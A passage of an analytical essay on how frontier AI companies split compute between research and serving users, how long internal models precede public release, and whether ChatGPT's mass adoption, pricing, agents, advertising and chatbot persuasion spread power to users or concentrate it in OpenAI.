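The OpenAI figure for 2024 includes $1 billion of research compute whose cost the company spread over several years, so the 69% is approximate. Epoch AI worked out Anthropic's cost of serving users from the company's reported revenue and profit margin.

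AI companies use less than half of their R&D compute to train the models that people have heard of. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies also use it for work such as trying out ideas, generating training data and training models that they never release.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips and had around a billion users. If half of the chips served users, there was one for every 1,150 users, so the average user had the equivalent of a whole chip for about 75 seconds a day. Business customers who run software agents around the clock get much more, and many free users get less.

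OpenAI's compute for research grew about threefold during 2025, even though research's share of the total fell from 69% to about 50%, because the total more than quadrupled. Compute for serving users grew about sevenfold. These estimates apply each year's split to the chips OpenAI had at the end of that year.

Spending has kept rising since. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If Anthropic still kept 60% for research, that would be almost $6 billion in three months. The share may be lower, because demand for its models has grown quickly.

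The companies could replace these estimates with measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company divides its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic has published a first set of its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor them. If OpenAI did the same, people could check each year whether the personal AGI was keeping up with the automated researcher.

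### How long the public waits

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, seven months later. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, so the public waited two to five months for it. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. Selected partners got it six weeks later, and the public got Fable, a model at about the same level, after 15 weeks.

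These intervals are not quite comparable, since two start at the end of training and one starts with staff use. The public also waited much longer if Fable doesn't count as a release of Mythos. Still, the intervals show no sign that the delay is growing. Three or four months is short by the standards of most industries, but its importance here depends on how much a company can now do in that time.

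New models also come out more often. Segreto (2026) calculates in *The Release Clock* that the major companies together released a frontier model every 38 days in 2023, every 14 days in 2025 and every 8 days in 2026. This faster pace is weaker evidence of a short gap than it appears, because five companies that each release a model every 40 days will together release one every 8 days. A company could also release a model every week after using each one internally for a year.

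Frequent releases make it costly to hold a good model back. Customers may leave if a rival's latest model is better, and a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on compute needs their money. Competition therefore pushes companies to release models even when they would gain from keeping them private.

Rivals are also fairly close behind. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, though the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. This compares only released models. If a leading company's internal model is three or four months ahead of its public one, an open-weight model that trails the public one by four months is seven or eight months behind the internal one. The makers of open-weight models presumably have better internal models too, but their users don't benefit from those until release.

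The best evidence against a runaway lead comes from the companies' internal models. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the same hypothesis within weeks of each other, proved the same conjecture on the same day, and separately found weaknesses in cryptography, so neither could have counted on being the only one to know for long. Two companies this close can limit each other's power to some extent, but that doesn't mean they limit their joint power over everyone else, since they can also cooperate, as they did in writing the December statement.

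How long rivals can stay close depends partly on how much computing power they can get. The top AI companies together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so others could in principle get enough to compete. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. At those rates, OpenAI's share would rise by a third each year and more than double in three years.

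## Who gains from wide use

OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). That is roughly one for every five adults in the world, although some users are teenagers and some people have more than one account. Most users presumably find it useful, or they would stop, but it is less obvious that they gain power or that OpenAI loses any.

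### How far use has spread

OpenAI announced at the end of July that it had passed a billion active users, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports. By early November, ChatGPT had gained about 200 million more users in 60 days, according to 金融界's *OpenAI消费者产品负责人称，ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿、过去60天新增约2亿* (2026).

More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or about one user in twelve. Faisal writes that this is roughly double February's 50 million, but warns that the earlier figure covered only individual subscriptions, while the new one includes business subscriptions. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* puts paying business users in February at more than 9 million. Counting both groups, the total rose about 70%, from about 59 million to 100 million.

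*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough account of what people do with the chatbot. Most of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which gave them access to its records. They took a representative sample of conversations on personal accounts up to July 2025 and used software to sort the messages by topic and purpose, so no researcher had to read them. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%.

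OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the same study, sorts messages by what the user wanted. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages and wanted the model to produce something in 40%. The remaining 11% were mostly reflection and play. About one message in ten involved tutoring, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The economist David Deming, who co-wrote the study, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that this was "not a very good story for those predicting huge productivity gains". But the study left out business accounts and the API, where people do more of their paid work.

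Newer figures show people relying on ChatGPT more for advice. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, while coding help has fallen to 4.6%. Programmers have probably moved to specialised tools such as OpenAI's Codex rather than given up on AI.

ChatGPT's early users were mostly men in rich countries, but that has changed. By July 2025, 52% of users whose names suggested a gender had typically feminine names, up from 37% eighteen months earlier. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that the number of users has grown fastest in Africa, Asia and less developed countries. This growth is relative to each region's starting point, so the gap between regions can still widen. If use rises from 1% to 5% of people in one country and from 20% to 50% in another,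 it has grown faster in the first, but the gap between them has widened from 19 percentage points to 45.

Anthropic's data show that AI use still differs widely between countries. In its Economic Index of September 2025, Anthropic divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Singapore scored 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, so use per working-age person was about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. In an update, Anthropic (2026) reported that use was becoming more even among American states but not among countries.

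Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) finds a smaller gap. It estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the "Global South". Microsoft counted anyone who used AI at all, while Anthropic measured how much people used one product that is especially popular with programmers. Trying a chatbot has spread much more evenly than using one heavily for work.

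### What $20 a month buys

If Altman is right that the cost of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year, a task that costs $10 today, such as checking a long contract for hidden unfavorable terms, will cost $1 in a year and 10 cents in two. A tenant who wouldn't spend $10 on this may well spend 10 cents. By then, however, the landlord's lawyer may be spending $10 on the same job with a newer model that reads more carefully and looks up the case law.

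The same rule gives the length of the tenant's wait. Someone who can afford only 1/k of the newest model's price gets its present abilities after log₁₀ k years, which is one year for a tenth of the price and two years for a hundredth. If prices fell only threefold a year, the wait for a hundredth of the price would be more than four years. A two-year delay could decide a dispute with someone who has the newest model, but it hardly matters to a patient who wants to understand a blood test if the cheap model is already good enough for that.

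OpenAI's Dots are a recent example. They are agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps using other software, and they can browse the web, send emails and buy things. OpenAI launched them in September for subscribers paying at least $100 a month. On 2 December it extended them to the $20 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*), which lowered the minimum price of access by 80% in nine weeks.

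OpenAI managed this partly by having Dots send many tasks to less expensive models, which need less computing power than the flagship. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much on the harder everyday tasks as GPT-6 Astra, which Dots used at launch. A subscriber paying $20 may not notice any difference when the task is ordering groceries.

Prices rose at the top of the range. On the day OpenAI launched Dots, it introduced a $500-a-month plan with the largest allowance and cut the allowance on its $200 plan without lowering the price, according to Forlini's *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (2026).

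More than nine in ten ChatGPT users don't pay, so they don't have a Dot. For someone who earns $200 a month, the $20 plan would take a tenth of their income. At the launch, Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market agent for billions of people someday (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026)). Meta already offers its rival agent, Muse, for free and plans to fund it by taking a cut of users' purchases.

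Today's prices may also be lower than OpenAI can sustain. Forlini cites forecasts that it will burn $45 billion in cash this year, more than it had expected. Much of that goes on research and data centres rather than on answering questions, but its investors will eventually want a return, and users are the most obvious source.

### The capability overhang

OpenAI argues that most people already have access to far more AI capability than they use. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tried to measure this gap by counting reasoning tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes while working out an answer. Among subscribers on the same $20 plan, a power user, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. Power users got almost three times as much reasoning per message, so they must also have sent roughly two and a half times as many messages.

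The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much reasoning as the median subscriber, even without counting Codex. The comparison between subscribers found a sevenfold difference, which price can't explain because they all pay the same. OpenAI attributes the overhang to a lack of "agency", by which it means the ability and incentive to use AI for real work. Although OpenAI presents wide access as a way to spread power, it concedes that access is only "the admission ticket".

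heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that more reasoning tokens don't prove higher productivity, and that more use would mainly benefit OpenAI. Among OpenAI's signs of underuse is that 19% of people with business accounts had never tried data analysis. As heise points out, some of them may have no data to analyse. Nor is a sevenfold difference between heavy and typical users very surprising. The keenest readers in a town probably borrow many times as many library books as the typical resident, and the rest may simply have other things to do.

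Some people gain a lot from deeper use. OpenAI describes a Dutch doctor, Fleurique Franke, who runs two clinics with about 4,300 patients. She built customised versions of ChatGPT that draft replies to patients from national guidelines, and she estimates that this saves a third of her time. Like the hypothetical clinic in the farming town, her clinics now have a lot to lose if the service changes.

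OpenAI's own staff show how people use AI when they hardly have to think about cost. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much. Outside the company, the number of people using Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, but adoption was still lower and less even. More output doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more useful work. Even so, part of the gap in use between OpenAI's staff and its customers may come from what customers have to pay, and teaching them to use AI wouldn't close that part.

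People may also learn by using AI. OpenAI reports that six months after joining, people send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task, though the second figure is a running total and can't fall. Anthropic found that long-standing Claude users get better results, which The Decoder notes could widen inequality. According to NeuronFeed, the advantage remained after Anthropic accounted for users' countries and choice of tasks. Long-standing users may have improved with practice, or more skilled people may have signed up first. If practice explains the advantage, newer users should improve too, but they start behind.

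### Tutors and new businesses

Simo claimed that people who use AI tutors "learn twice as much as they do from human ones". The closest well-known result is in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, by Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025). In their trial, 194 Harvard physics students studied some material with a carefully designed AI tutor and some in a class built around group exercises. They learned about twice as much with the AI, in less time. But the trial compared the AI tutor with a class, not with a human tutor, and Harvard students are not typical learners.

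Three randomised trials from 2026 tested AI tutors in more ordinary conditions, with mixed results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* found that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and it was more than a typical year's progress there. Students who were already stronger gained the most.

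In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the learning site Khan Academy. Students who also had an AI tutor seldom used it, and they made small gains similar to those of students who had only the site. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues followed 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

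None of these trials supports Simo's claim as a general rule. The Sierra Leone result is still impressive, since good teaching is scarce in many of the places where ChatGPT is growing fastest. But teachers organised the work in that trial, and giving everyone an account doesn't provide teachers.

Starting a business is closer to what people usually mean by economic power. Simo cites a 2024 Shopify report that people working alone launched businesses 70% faster with AI. But people who are quick to adopt AI may well have launched faster even without it, and a business that opens sooner doesn't necessarily last longer.

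In a randomised trial in Kenya, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some small business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). On average, it made no clear difference to how their businesses performed. Owners who had been doing well did roughly 15 to 20% better with it, and those who had been struggling did nearly 10% worse. The struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems, where general advice was less useful. Today's models would probably advise them better, but an owner still has to know which suggestions to follow.

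American business applications show no obvious AI boom up to 2024. The Census Bureau counted about 3.5 million in 2019, 5.4 million in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, and 5.2 million in 2024. These figures are too old to reflect agents like Dots, so the boom Altman still expects may have started since.

Agents might give people power in smaller ways. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a rise in someone's internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another example, it finds that a television has become $300 cheaper since the user bought it and prepares a refund request. Companies make a lot of money from customers who never get round to complaining. An agent that always complained on their behalf would reduce the companies' power over them.

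### What OpenAI gets from a billion users

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, Ben Thompson asked Altman whether a website with a billion daily users or the best model would be worth more in five years. Altman answered, "The 1-billion user site I think." He expected AI to resemble the transistor, which spread into everything and gave no single company a lasting advantage. He thought most models would soon become commodities, except those at the very leading edge.

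This answer is awkward for OpenAI's claim that wide use keeps power from gathering in companies like itself, because Altman ranked users above the model as a source of value. His reason is better news for users, who can leave if many companies sell good models. But Altman also wanted people to sign in to other companies' services with a personal AI that had learned about them over the years. That would be convenient and, as he said, optional, but it would make leaving harder.

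The simplest gain is revenue. If all 100 million subscribers paid $20 a month, OpenAI would receive $24 billion a year, though some pay less and some much more. The other 1.1 billion users pay nothing but can still bring in money through advertising. An average of $10 a year from each would add $11 billion.

Altman told Thompson that he hoped OpenAI wouldn't need advertising, though he didn't rule it out. He preferred the idea of charging a fee of about 2% on purchases people found through ChatGPT, without letting sellers pay for better placement. Ten months later, OpenAI described the free version as "supported by advertising" and listed that version among the ways the company widens access.

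That is a fair description, since advertising paid for radio and much of the press long before it paid for search engines. Advertising also gives OpenAI a second group of customers, whose interests can conflict with those of its users. Thompson pointed out that people type so much into ChatGPT that even crude advertisements could match their interests unusually well. OpenAI has said that advertisers don't influence the answers, but a user who asks which mattress to buy has no practical way to check.

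Agents would make this information more detailed. To be useful, a Dot may need to read someone's email and calendar, and it remembers earlier conversations and decisions. Forlini suggests that strict privacy laws may be why OpenAI didn't offer Dots in Europe at first. OpenAI also learns a lot from users as a group. Its *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) breaks down use by 165 kinds of work activity across nearly 100 countries. OpenAI has published this data, but it can study its own records in much finer detail when deciding which product to build next.

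A large audience also helps a company raise capital but doesn't guarantee success. In December OpenAI was struggling to reach its latest fundraising target of $20 billion, even after lowering both the amount and its valuation, according to press reports that Forlini cites. heise suggests that OpenAI could still become "too big to fail" if enough governments and companies depend on it. OpenAI says, for instance, that every secondary school in Estonia now has its education product. Estonian students may benefit, and their government would have a reason to help if OpenAI ran into trouble.

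Companies have sometimes enlisted their users in political fights. In July 2015, when New York City planned to cap the number of Uber's cars, Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app, named after the mayor, which showed passengers how long they might have to wait under the cap. The city dropped the plan within days. In March 2024, TikTok urged its American users to phone Congress. Calls flooded congressional offices, but the House still voted 352 to 65 to ban the app unless it was sold.

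### Influence over what people believe

By November, people were sending ChatGPT about a fifth as many search-type queries as Google receives, according to 金融界. A search engine chooses which pages to show, while a chatbot also writes the summary, which is all many people read. If chatbots are persuasive, whoever trains them can therefore affect what many people believe.

Controlled studies suggest that chatbots can shift voters' preferences. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election, with the chatbot instructed to support one of the candidates. Likely Trump voters moved about four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale when it argued for her, and likely Harris voters moved about one and a half points towards Donald Trump when it argued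 for him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by around ten points.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), compared 19 models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Tailoring arguments to the individual helped much less. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate. A company that hosts a model controls its training and standing instructions, so the company's power to persuade depends more on that control than on knowing each user well.

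People don't always notice when an AI influences their opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI writing assistant that favoured one answer. They report in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* that the assistant changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Most of those who used it didn't think it was biased.

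Small effects can matter at this scale. If a company's chatbot discussed an election with 20 million voters and moved one in 200 from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 200,000 votes. Real influence would probably be weaker than in the experiments, where people agreed to have a whole conversation about politics. Rivals and journalists also test popular chatbots for bias, and there is no sign that OpenAI has tried to swing an election. Persuasion can also do good. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that a conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% for at least two months.

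### Benefit and dependence

A user's benefit from ChatGPT and OpenAI's power over that user can grow together. Suppose a shopkeeper pays $20 a month for ChatGPT, and it is worth $200 a month to her because it does her accounts and chases late payments, so she is $180 a month better off. If a rival's assistant would leave her $170 a month better off, she would lose only $10 a month by switching, so OpenAI has little power over her.

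Figures on users, messages and reasoning tokens give some indication of the shopkeeper's $180 monthly benefit, but OpenAI's power over her depends on the $10 she would lose by switching. Wider use can increase the benefit while keeping the cost of switching small, as long as rivals improve at the same pace. It can also increase both. After a year, a Dot that knows her suppliers, her prices and which customers pay late might leave her $250 a month better off, while a rival's assistant starting from nothing might still offer only $170. She would have gained $70 a month by staying, but OpenAI could make her up to $80 a month worse off before she had a reason to leave.
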